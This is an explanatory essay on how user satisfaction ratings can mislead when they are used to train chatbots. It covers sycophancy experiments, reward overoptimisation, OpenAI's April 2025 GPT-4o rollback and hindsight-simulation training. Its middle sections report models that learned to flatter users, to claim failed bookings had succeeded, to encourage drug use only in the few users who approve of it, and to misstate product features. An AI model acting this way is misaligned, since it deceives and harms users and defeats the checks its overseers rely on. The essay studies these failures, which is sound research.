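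In a second study, 198 people wrote two complaint emails, got feedback on their drafts from one of the personas and revised them. People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default. An automatic grader scored the two groups' final emails about the same. On a five-point scale, the objective persona's estimated advantage was 0.03, and the data are compatible with anything from −0.13 to 0.18. The task was easy, though, and candour might matter more for a business plan with a fatal flaw.

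### Approval before and after regret

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of feedback on Claude, covers people who were using the model for their own purposes. It sorted more than 500,000 rated interactions by whether they could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that strangers were watching him, call a user's partner toxic when she asked for a moral judgment, or write all of a user's messages to a romantic partner.

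Rated interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions received a thumbs up more often than rated interactions overall. The pattern held across subject areas, so it wasn't because people rate personal conversations more kindly than technical ones. But the study could not show what the same users would have thought of a more careful reply.

As described earlier, approval stayed high when users had adopted a false belief, but fell well below the baseline when they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted. Many regretted doing so, saying things like "it wasn't me".

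This fits the idea that people withdraw their approval when they learn how things turned out. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers identified users who had gone against their values partly by whether they expressed regret, and people who say they regret a conversation will tend to rate it badly. Other users may have sent a message Claude wrote, been delighted with the result and never mentioned it again. The study can't show how many of the people who gave a thumbs up would have changed their minds.

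Preference votes show a similar pull towards agreement. Naveed and Fain cite a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues as evidence that people's votes can favour responses that agree with them even when those responses are no more truthful. Reward models may not all reward agreement strongly, though. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, on 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement. The researchers generated 32 replies to each prompt and used the preference model to pick the best from samples of increasing size. Larger samples barely changed how likely it was to pick a reply that took over. Anthropic had trained this preference model to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset some of the pull seen in the thumbs ratings.

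### Would people withdraw their approval if they knew?

One view is that people's approval of flattery usually isn't genuine, because they mistake it for an impartial opinion and would think less of it if they knew it was flattery.

There is some evidence that they do. Participants in the live chats were about as likely to describe the supportive model as objective or unbiased (7%) as the critical one (8%). *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three other experiments in which people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. If the woman gives five stars because she thinks a neutral party has cleared her, her rating is based on a mistake, since the strongly flattering persona would quite possibly have cleared her brother too.

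She may also lack facts about the quarrel that bear directly on her question. Her brother may have thought the party was for family, or may have been trying for months to mend things between them. In the live chats, the supportive model raised the other person's point of view in fewer than one in ten replies, and the critical model did so much more often.

People also say they want truthful answers. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But it's easy to ask for truthfulness in a survey, and respondents may be thinking of questions about history rather than about their own families.

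None of this shows that people would change their ratings if they knew the model was flattering them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences might shift once people see the flattery, just as people lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. In their live-chat experiment, they collected the ratings before telling every participant whether the model had instructions to agree or disagree with them, so they didn't test this.

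### The case for letting people have it

The opposing view is that many people know what they are getting. Someone who rings her mother after a quarrel with her brother doesn't expect an impartial hearing. She wants to feel that somebody is on her side, and afterwards she may be calm enough to ring him. A chatbot that does this for her at two in the morning has given her something valuable, and she already knows that it is biased in her favour, just as she knows that her mother is.

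The evidence gives this view some support. In Naveed and Fain's studies, people who got the agreeable default wrote emails that were just as good and changed their opinions about as often, so they had no detectable loss on either measure. People who talked to the objective persona did lose confidence in their opinions more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the default. Whether that was good for them depends on whether they had been overconfident, which the study couldn't measure. Extra flattery also didn't raise ratings, which is evidence against the fear that people will always prefer the more flattering of two models.

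Training a model not to flatter users who prefer flattery may be paternalistic. *Who's in Charge?*, which is mainly about the dangers of relying on AI, accepts part of this worry. It argues that deferring to someone else isn't harmful in itself, and allows that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. It also argues that an AI risks disempowering a user when it replaces her values with its own, however good its intentions. By this standard, a model that lectures the woman about family duty when she wanted sympathy is also overstepping.

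John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, others may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky and he knows it, the decision is his. By the same reasoning, a developer would be allowed to correct a mistaken preference for flattery but not to overrule an informed one. This also suggests that developers could tell people about the flattery and let them choose, instead of removing it.

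The charge of paternalism has limits, though. Developers have to give a model some default behaviour, and users can still seek reassurance elsewhere if the model doesn't flatter them. The charge would be stronger if a user explicitly asked for encouragement and the developer didn't let the model give it. A model can also sometimes comfort people without taking sides, for example by telling the woman that the quarrel sounds painful. That may be enough for some people, but others may feel supported only if the model agrees with them.

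More importantly, paternalism concerns people's own good, and quarrels involve somebody else. If supportive replies make people less willing to apologise, the brother bears some of the harm, though he never rated the conversation. The woman could know everything about the model, sincerely prefer it and still treat him unfairly. Her satisfaction would be genuine, but that wouldn't show that the model should behave that way.

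### Telling people and asking again

An experiment could measure how much approval of flattery depends on ignorance. Researchers could recruit people who had recently quarrelled with someone and whose opponents also agree to take part. A panel would hear both sides and judge who had behaved reasonably, so that the researchers could tell deserved support from flattery. They would then randomly assign each participant a model that always takes their side or one that judges the case on its merits. Half of each group would get a warm version and half a neutral one, to separate the effect of agreement from that of tone.

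After the chat, participants would rate their satisfaction. The researchers would then explain the model's instructions to some of them and show them what it had told their opponent. The rest would learn an irrelevant fact, such as the model's release date. Everyone would then rate the same conversation again. The group given the irrelevant fact serves as a control, since ratings may change just because people give them twice.

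Let F₁ and C₁ be the average ratings for the flattering and the candid model before the explanation, and F₂ and C₂ the averages after it, corrected for any change in the group that learned the irrelevant fact. The share of the preference that survives is:

surviving share = (F₂ − C₂) / (F₁ − C₁)

Suppose the flattering model's average rating falls from 5.6 to 5.2 after the explanation, while the candid model's stays at 5.1. The gap has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1. This could mean that everyone still slightly prefers the flattering model, or that most people no longer prefer it while a minority prefer it as strongly as before. Only that minority would support the view that people knowingly choose flattery, so the researchers would need to look at individual changes as well as the average.

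The explanation could also mislead people. If they hear that a model was flattering them, they may lower their ratings to avoid looking vain. Showing them the model's reply to their opponent, without mentioning flattery, would reduce this problem. So would offering them a private choice of model for their next quarrel, since a choice with consequences may be harder to fake than a rating. People might also start to doubt support they deserved, much as participants in the health-message study marked down advice after learning how it had been produced. The panel's verdicts would help detect this. If ratings fell as much among people who had behaved reasonably as among those who hadn't, the explanation would be causing general distrust.

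The researchers should also ask again how sure people are that they were right and whether they intend to make peace. In the second *Science* experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written a reply and others that a person had. People trusted the reply less and rated it lower when they thought it came from an AI, but its support influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much. Knowing that a reply comes from an AI is different from knowing that it is flattery, but the result suggests that people can trust a source less and still be influenced by it. A participant who learns that the model would have agreed with anyone might lower her rating of the reply and still not call her brother to make peace.

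## What happens when a model is trained on a satisfaction signal?

The flattery experiments measured what people thought of models that stayed the same. Developers also train models to earn better ratings, and a measure that works well for observing models can stop working once it is used to train them.

Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart on any reply, though only about 0.1% of replies get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not directly trained to earn hearts, the model's average predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users left them.

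They then used the predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. When they gave this reward the most weight, live users left 28% more hearts. The paper's introduction says that helpfulness and safety held up, but its results show both scores falling. Too much training on hearts also made the model keep ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!". People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so an affectionate farewell can get one even when it doesn't help the user.

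Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The ten earlier versions differed for many reasons, and those that received more hearts may well have been better. Training on hearts reinforces anything that gets them, including tricks that none of those versions used.

### How much of a high score is error?

Suppose a model writes many replies to the same request, and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n sampling. Let each reply's score S be the sum of its quality Q and an error E. Both are normally distributed with an average of zero, and they are independent of each other. Define k as quality's share of the variance:

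k = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

The quantity Q − kS is then uncorrelated with the score, because

Cov(Q − kS, S) = Var(Q) − k(Var(Q) + Var(E)) = 0

With normal variables like these, no correlation means independence, so the average of Q − kS is zero whatever the score. The expected quality of a reply with score s is therefore:

E[Q | S = s] = k·s

If quality and error have equal variances, k is one half. A winning reply that scores four points above average is then expected to be two points better than average, with error accounting for the other two. The developer picked it partly because it was good and partly because its score was too high by chance.

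Even so, picking the reply with the highest score helps. In the table, quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, a scoring flaw also gives one reply in a thousand an extra 20 points, regardless of its quality.

| Replies to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
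| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

With normal errors, choosing from more replies always gives a better winner, though the score overstates the improvement. With the flaw, quality rises and then falls as the number of replies grows, because a set of 1,000 will probably include one with the undeserved 20 points. The flaw would be easy to miss in an ordinary validation study, since it lowers the correlation between score and quality only from 0.71 to 0.65. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are far more common than in a normal distribution, larger and larger errors keep appearing as replies are added. The winner's quality can then fall all the way back to that of a reply picked at random.

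Training can have a worse result than this because a model can learn to cause errors in the score, as well as benefit from those that would occur anyway. Suppose the airline's agent can put its effort into solving the problem, which raises both quality and score by one point, or into sounding reassuring, which raises only the score, by two points. Training on the score will favour reassurance, and quality may fall below its starting level because the agent puts less effort into solving the problem.

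### Approval rises, then real quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the "true" reward. They used this model to label which response in each pair was better, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller models using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

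The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities for different responses have moved from the original model's. If d is the square root of that divergence, then for best-of-n sampling:

true reward gained = d(α − βd)

α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when d is α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

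Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed errors alone could not produce this fall. They think the main cause is that optimisation leads to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, it may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline and raised the peak.

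The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train a language model directly on preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for the true reward. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

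Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much preference data a developer needs before moving a model a given distance. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(smaller of K and log M)

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Raising K helps only until it reaches about log M, which grows very slowly as M increases. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

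They tested the formula with M ranging from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well. With the smallest reward models, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. A large reward model again stood in for people, so the results leave out people's own mistakes, which more comparisons would not correct.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

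On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift.

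Before the release, OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares groups who get different versions, and those users seemed to like it. But such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. A model trained partly on thumbs ratings should get good thumbs ratings, so the test could confirm that the training had worked without showing whether the update was good for users.

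OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than these impressions, which it now calls the wrong decision.

The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. These changes don't include removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training.

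This account is good evidence that test users can be satisfied with a model that has a problem, but weaker evidence that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the problem. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and called its explanation an early assessment. Similarly, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes most of the evidence that training on preferences increases sycophancy as observational and unable to separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method.

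### Treating susceptible users differently

Anyone who uses a flattering model can see the flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on user feedback could produce harmful behaviour that most users would never see.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in repeated rounds. In each round, it talked to simulated users, other language models gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained it to produce more replies like the approved ones. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, much as the airline's agent did with the refund.

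In another setting, which imitated therapy, some simulated users approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit, such as drug use, while others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage the habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This would barely affect an average over all users. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

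Attempts to prevent such behaviour had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added examples from safety training, which made up to three quarters of the training data in some runs. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began discouraging people from making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

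Problem behaviour also rose when the same researchers trained Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with real users. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' experiments as evidence from real people, but those experiments had the training bugs described earlier.

Simulated users may also be too easy to please. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more so. The simulations therefore can't show how often real training would produce targeted harm, only that it can happen when a few users reward bad behaviour and the model can recognise them. Both conditions seem plausible for a chatbot that remembers its users.

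### Choosing the version that voters like best

Developers can run into the same problem without training on votes if they make many versions of a model and release the one with the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that let companies test unreleased versions under false names and withdraw them without publishing their scores. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

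Some versions of a model will score well by luck, so publishing only the best score overstates the model's performance. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing 20.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation had assumed how widely the scores would vary. Its own analysis put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a model wins about half its contests, 3,000 votes leave a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. Arena adds that new votes after release remove the gain from luck.

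Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena answered that the difference was within the margin of error. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise until enough new votes arrive.

Versions can also differ in ways that voters care about. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical response to the simulation, argues that the paper confused luck with real differences like these, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. But "best" here means most popular with voters. New votes will correct a lucky score, but any advantage a model gets from long or flattering replies will remain if the new voters also prefer them.

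In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it entered was customised to optimise for human preference. They then added the publicly available version separately.

Singh and colleagues also tested what a company could gain by training on data from the leaderboard. They trained three copies of a model on mixes containing 0%, 30% or 70% leaderboard data. On 500 difficult prompts from the site, the 0% copy beat Llama-3.1-8B 23.5% of the time, and the 70% copy beat it 49.9% of the time. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that a language model judged the answers, so the gain may not carry over to real votes. The small fall on MMLU isn't much evidence that users would be worse off.

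Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, while Arena was defending its own product. The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's first reply had skipped the main issue, that companies could test dozens of versions and keep the losing scores secret. As of September 2025, Arena, by then called LMArena, still allowed companies to test several versions privately, but it now marked a score as preliminary until enough people had voted after the model's release.

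### Combining several signals

A developer could reward a model for several things, so that a trick that inflates one score doesn't increase the overall reward. In the earlier example, half of the winner's apparent gain was error. If the developer averages four scores with independent errors, error makes up only a fifth of the gain. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share falls only to about 38%, and adding more equally correlated scores can't bring it below a third.

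Four surveys of the airline's customers would have highly correlated errors, because none of the customers can see the database. Combining a survey with a database check would be better. But even a good check can lose its influence if the developer gives it too little weight, as OpenAI thinks happened with GPT-4o. In Meta's experiment with hearts, helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased.

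Another team at Meta made less direct use of users' reactions when training AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). They found these reactions noisy even after heavy filtering, so the main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. They used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation only to help select training examples, and say that using such signals well in reinforcement learning remains an open problem. They still aimed to increase engagement, and seven of the eight new versions they released did so, but that doesn't show whether users were better off.

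### Limiting how far the model can move

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from the original. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. A penalty can still prevent the later decline in true reward, but only if the developer knows roughly where to stop. The developer can't tell this from the smaller reward model's score, because it keeps rising.

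Training can also do a lot of damage while changing the model only slightly on average. The penalty usually averages the distance from the original model over all conversations. If training moves the model 5 units in 2% of conversations and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is only 0.1, so the penalty might do little to stop the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. The penalty also doesn't correct faults that the original model already has.

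*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a more specific restriction, which prevents training from making the model agree with users more than it did before, but otherwise keeps it as close as possible to the model that ordinary training would have produced. This directly addresses one fault, but the developer has to know about the fault and be able to measure it, and the model can still be as agreeable as it was before training.

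### Keeping some measures out of training

If a measure of satisfaction plays no part in training, the model has no chance to learn to exploit the measure's errors. A developer can compare this measure with the reward as training proceeds, and has a reason to stop training if the reward keeps rising while the measure falls.

The held-back measure needs different sources of error from the training signal. Nie and colleagues guided reinforcement learning with one preference model and added a second when they evaluated the results. The second model can catch faults specific to the first, but both learned from the same annotators' preferences, so neither is likely to catch a mistake that the annotators shared. The measure also has to cover the users and tasks where training might cause harm. Williams and colleagues ran tests that weren't used in the training on user feedback, but the tests missed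 the targeted behaviour because they didn't include the kinds of conversation that triggered it.

The airline could train its agent on customer ratings and database checks, and separately phone a random sample of customers two weeks after each chat. It could also train on ratings given after the outcome is known, but it would then need another measure to check the result. Even if it never trains on the phone calls, using them to choose between versions of the agent makes them a somewhat less reliable check. With a few versions and many calls, luck would add little to the winner's score. If the airline tries hundreds of versions and keeps the one with the warmest answers, it may end up with an agent that is good at leaving people with a pleasant memory of the chat, so it would need to survey new customers, with some new questions, before trusting the result.

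## Does asking after the outcome is known give a truer answer?

If the airline phones the traveller for a rating two weeks after her chat, she will know that no refund came. A hindsight rating is one that someone gives after seeing what followed from an interaction. Hers should be a better guide to genuine satisfaction than her five stars.

But the airline has to wait two weeks for her answer, and it can discover that its agent misleads people only after the agent has misled them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid both problems, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model predicts the outcome, and the rater sees the prediction before giving a judgement.

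### How hindsight simulation works

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise people on what to buy. It has four steps:

1. A customer asks the chatbot about three products, then buys one or leaves. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them.
2. A language model acting as a "world model" predicts the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
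3. A rater who has seen both the conversation and the result compares the service with another shop's and picks the better one.
4. The researchers train the chatbot towards the kind of conversation that raters picked.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the second step, so the rater has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The paper describes the difference using two values, which in simplified form are:

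foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(a, s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(a, s)

Here a is what the customer does, s is a possible state of the world (for example, which televisions have the right resolution), and U is how well she does as a result. After the conversation, she gives each state s a probability b(s). The world model gives it a probability w(s) without reading the conversation.

The conversation affects both the foresight value and the hindsight value by changing what the customer does. It also changes b, so a chatbot can raise the foresight value by persuading her that a bad television is a good one. It can't change w, so it can raise the hindsight value only by leading her to a better decision.

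### A television with the wrong resolution

The paper scores each customer's decision. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

In one example, a customer needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one. Television A costs $1,860 and C costs $1,438, and both are 8K. B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give a resolution. If B isn't 8K, buying C scores 1, buying A scores 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77, and buying B scores −1. Buying B makes sense only if it has at least an 87% chance of being 8K.

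A chatbot trained on immediate feedback said television B was 8K, and the customer bought it. One trained with hindsight recommended television C. In another example, none of the televisions was 8K. The first chatbot said two were, while the hindsight-trained one said none were.

The table shows how the scale would value these replies if the customer believed what she heard and B was not 8K.

| What the shop sells | Chatbot's reply | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
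|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 8K televisions | False: B is 8K | Buys B | 1 | −1 |
| Two 8K televisions | True: C is the cheapest | Buys C | 1 | 1 |
| No 8K televisions | False: two are 8K | Buys the cheaper of the two | 1 | −1 |
| No 8K televisions | True: none are 8K | Leaves | 0 | 0 |

In foresight, the false reply rates as high as the true one when the shop has a suitable television, and higher when it has none. A real customer might even prefer the false reply in the first shop, because she thinks she has saved $428. In hindsight, the true reply rates higher in both shops.

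### What the training did

Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and raters and served as the world model. In the main experiments, buyers learned only about the product they had bought, which the paper calls partial hindsight. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B as a shopping assistant, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

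| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with the large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A rating of 0.97 is equivalent to 4.94 stars out of 5, but an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of these customers had bought something unsuitable, because no decision can score below −1. Hindsight training did much better, but its average utility of 0.18 is not far above the 0 that a customer would score by never buying anything. The lower ratings under hindsight training appear to come from customers who had seen the outcome, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.97. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses showed the same broad pattern.

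Training on immediate feedback made the chatbot's claims less truthful but left its estimated beliefs about as accurate as before. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested the trained models again, varying the information they had about the cheapest product in each shop. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed it had the feature 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. When the model had no information either way, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims to customers depended on those beliefs much less after training.

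Some of the benefit of hindsight training carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training but fell slightly, to 0.43, with immediate feedback. Hindsight training seems to do little to reduce flattery, since the model's score on a test of how far its answers shifted to suit a user's opinions only improved from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

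### What real customers thought

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with a set requirement. Half got answers from a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and half from one trained with hindsight. Participants made a decision and rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers kept or returned the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

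| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were practically the same for both models, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either one. People who gave the hindsight-trained model higher immediate ratings tended to have made better decisions, but the other model's ratings had no detectable relationship to decision quality. The same question, asked of the same kind of people, was therefore a somewhat valid measure of benefit for one model and apparently useless for the other.

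This is good evidence that people withdraw their approval when they learn that a chatbot misled them about something they needed. But the experiment made it unusually easy for them to find out. The researchers gave participants one requirement, and participants then read whether the product met it. They hadn't spent their own money or lived with the television. Participants in each task also got answers from the same prewritten set, and there were only ten tasks, so the results are less certain than you'd expect from the number of participants.

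### Where simulated hindsight falls short

People who have seen an outcome may still lack relevant facts. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $950 model and a $770 model both had them, but the hindsight-trained chatbot told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it, and simulated hindsight would have confirmed that its racks were adjustable. She would have been satisfied without learning that she had overpaid by $180. The paper presents this as a failure of partial hindsight. The researchers also tested oracle hindsight, which shows raters the full facts about every product and should prevent this failure.

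The world model also has to be accurate enough. Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes give the chatbot no incentive to mislead customers, because nothing the chatbot says can change those mistakes. That is true of random mistakes, but a chatbot could learn to exploit predictable ones. If the world model always treated cheap televisions with no listed resolution as 8K, training would reward the chatbot for recommending them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result about imperfect evaluators in general. In its formal model, a sufficiently capable system will end up generalising in undesirable ways if the evaluator's errors follow a learnable pattern.

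The simulation also has to run for long enough. Suppose that each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. If the simulation stops after N steps, the paper's bound on the error in comparing two chatbots is:

maximum error = γ^(N+1) × largest possible difference between them

Fifty steps reduce the maximum error to less than 0.5% of the largest possible difference when γ is 0.9, but only to 60% when γ is 0.99. A short simulation is therefore enough for buying a television but may not be enough for choosing a career, where much of what matters happens years later.

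Most of the raters were simulated as well. In a separate check of ten cases, the large model agreed every time with the majority of 30 people about which shop was better, but with so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 69%. Nobody seems to have published a test of the method on a large commercial model, or on conversations without a clear requirement, such as those about whether to leave a job.

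### Regret as a measure

Counting returned products, like counting preference votes, reduces the effect of some people rating more harshly than others. But returning a product takes one click in an experiment, while returning a real purchase may mean finding the box and queuing at the post office, so people keep things they regret buying.

Regret also depends on how easily people can imagine a better outcome. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to compare two travellers who had missed their flights, one by five minutes and the other by half an hour. Nearly everyone thought the first would be more upset, although both had lost the same thing. Customers may likewise blame a chatbot more for a near miss than for a larger loss they never thought was avoidable.

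A lack of regret is even harder to interpret. In one group of about 50 cases from *Who's in Charge?*, users had adopted false beliefs from Claude and suffered consequences including lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble, but most still held the beliefs. They had experienced the outcome but had not connected it to the conversation. The paper notes that some people recognise this kind of harm only years later.

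### What people remember

People who know how things turned out may still misremember the interaction. Kahneman and Barbara Fredrickson found that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end (the peak–end rule) and give little weight to how long it lasted (duration neglect).

In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds as the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more pain in total. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, whose later ratings reflected the worst moment and the final minutes and had little to do with the length of the procedure.

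Suppose a chatbot annoys a customer at a steady 6 out of 10 for ten minutes. It annoys a second customer just as much for ten minutes, then spends ten more apologizing, which annoys her at 3 out of 10. If people remember the average of the peak and the end, the first customer remembers a 6 and the second a 4.5. But if we add up their annoyance minute by minute, the total is 60 for the first and 90 for the second. A developer who relied on later ratings could therefore improve its score by prolonging bad conversations with less annoying minutes.

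How much the timing of the question matters depends on why people use the model. Someone who wants a working spreadsheet probably cares most about the spreadsheet, and a developer can check a log to see how long it took. The experience is much of why people use a companion app, so it makes sense to ask about it during use as well as afterwards.

But enjoyable moments don't necessarily lead to lasting benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI models that sought a relationship with the user and models that avoided one. The relationship-seeking models made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment, but this effect wore off over repeated sessions, and the models brought no long-term improvement in well-being.

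### Good advice and bad luck

Outcomes depend on luck as well as on advice. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed that people judge the same decision more favourably when they hear that it turned out well, even if the decision-maker had the same information either way. Because of this outcome bias, a user who follows sensible advice but is unlucky may rate the advice poorly.

If each user's luck is independent, it averages out over enough ratings. Suppose one chatbot's advice works for 80% of users and another's for 60%. About 40 users of each would usually be enough to see that the first is better. If the second chatbot's advice worked for 78%, you would need more than 3,000 users of each. Averaging won't help if everyone has the same luck. A chatbot that told people to buy shares just before a crash will get bad hindsight ratings from nearly all of them.

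Ratings given after the outcome is known can also favour bad advice when the harm is rare but large. Suppose travel insurance costs £40, and one traveller in a hundred would otherwise lose £10,000. The insurance is worth buying, because going without it costs £100 on average. If a chatbot advises a hundred travellers to skip it, 99 come home £40 better off and give five stars, while the one who loses £10,000 gives one star, for an average of 4.96. If it advises them to buy, 99 may feel they wasted £40 and give four stars, while the one who claims gives five, for an average of 4.01. Collecting more ratings won't correct this, because one star is the lowest rating, even for a £10,000 loss.

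Simulation has an advantage here because it can show a rater several possible outcomes of the same advice and how likely each one is. Developers can also record what the model predicted when it gave the advice. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, argues that feedback based only on results doesn't separate what happened from whether the agent could have anticipated it. If a chatbot says that a plan has a 70% chance of working, and such plans work about 70% of the time, one failure is no reason to rate the advice lower.

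### Crediting one conversation

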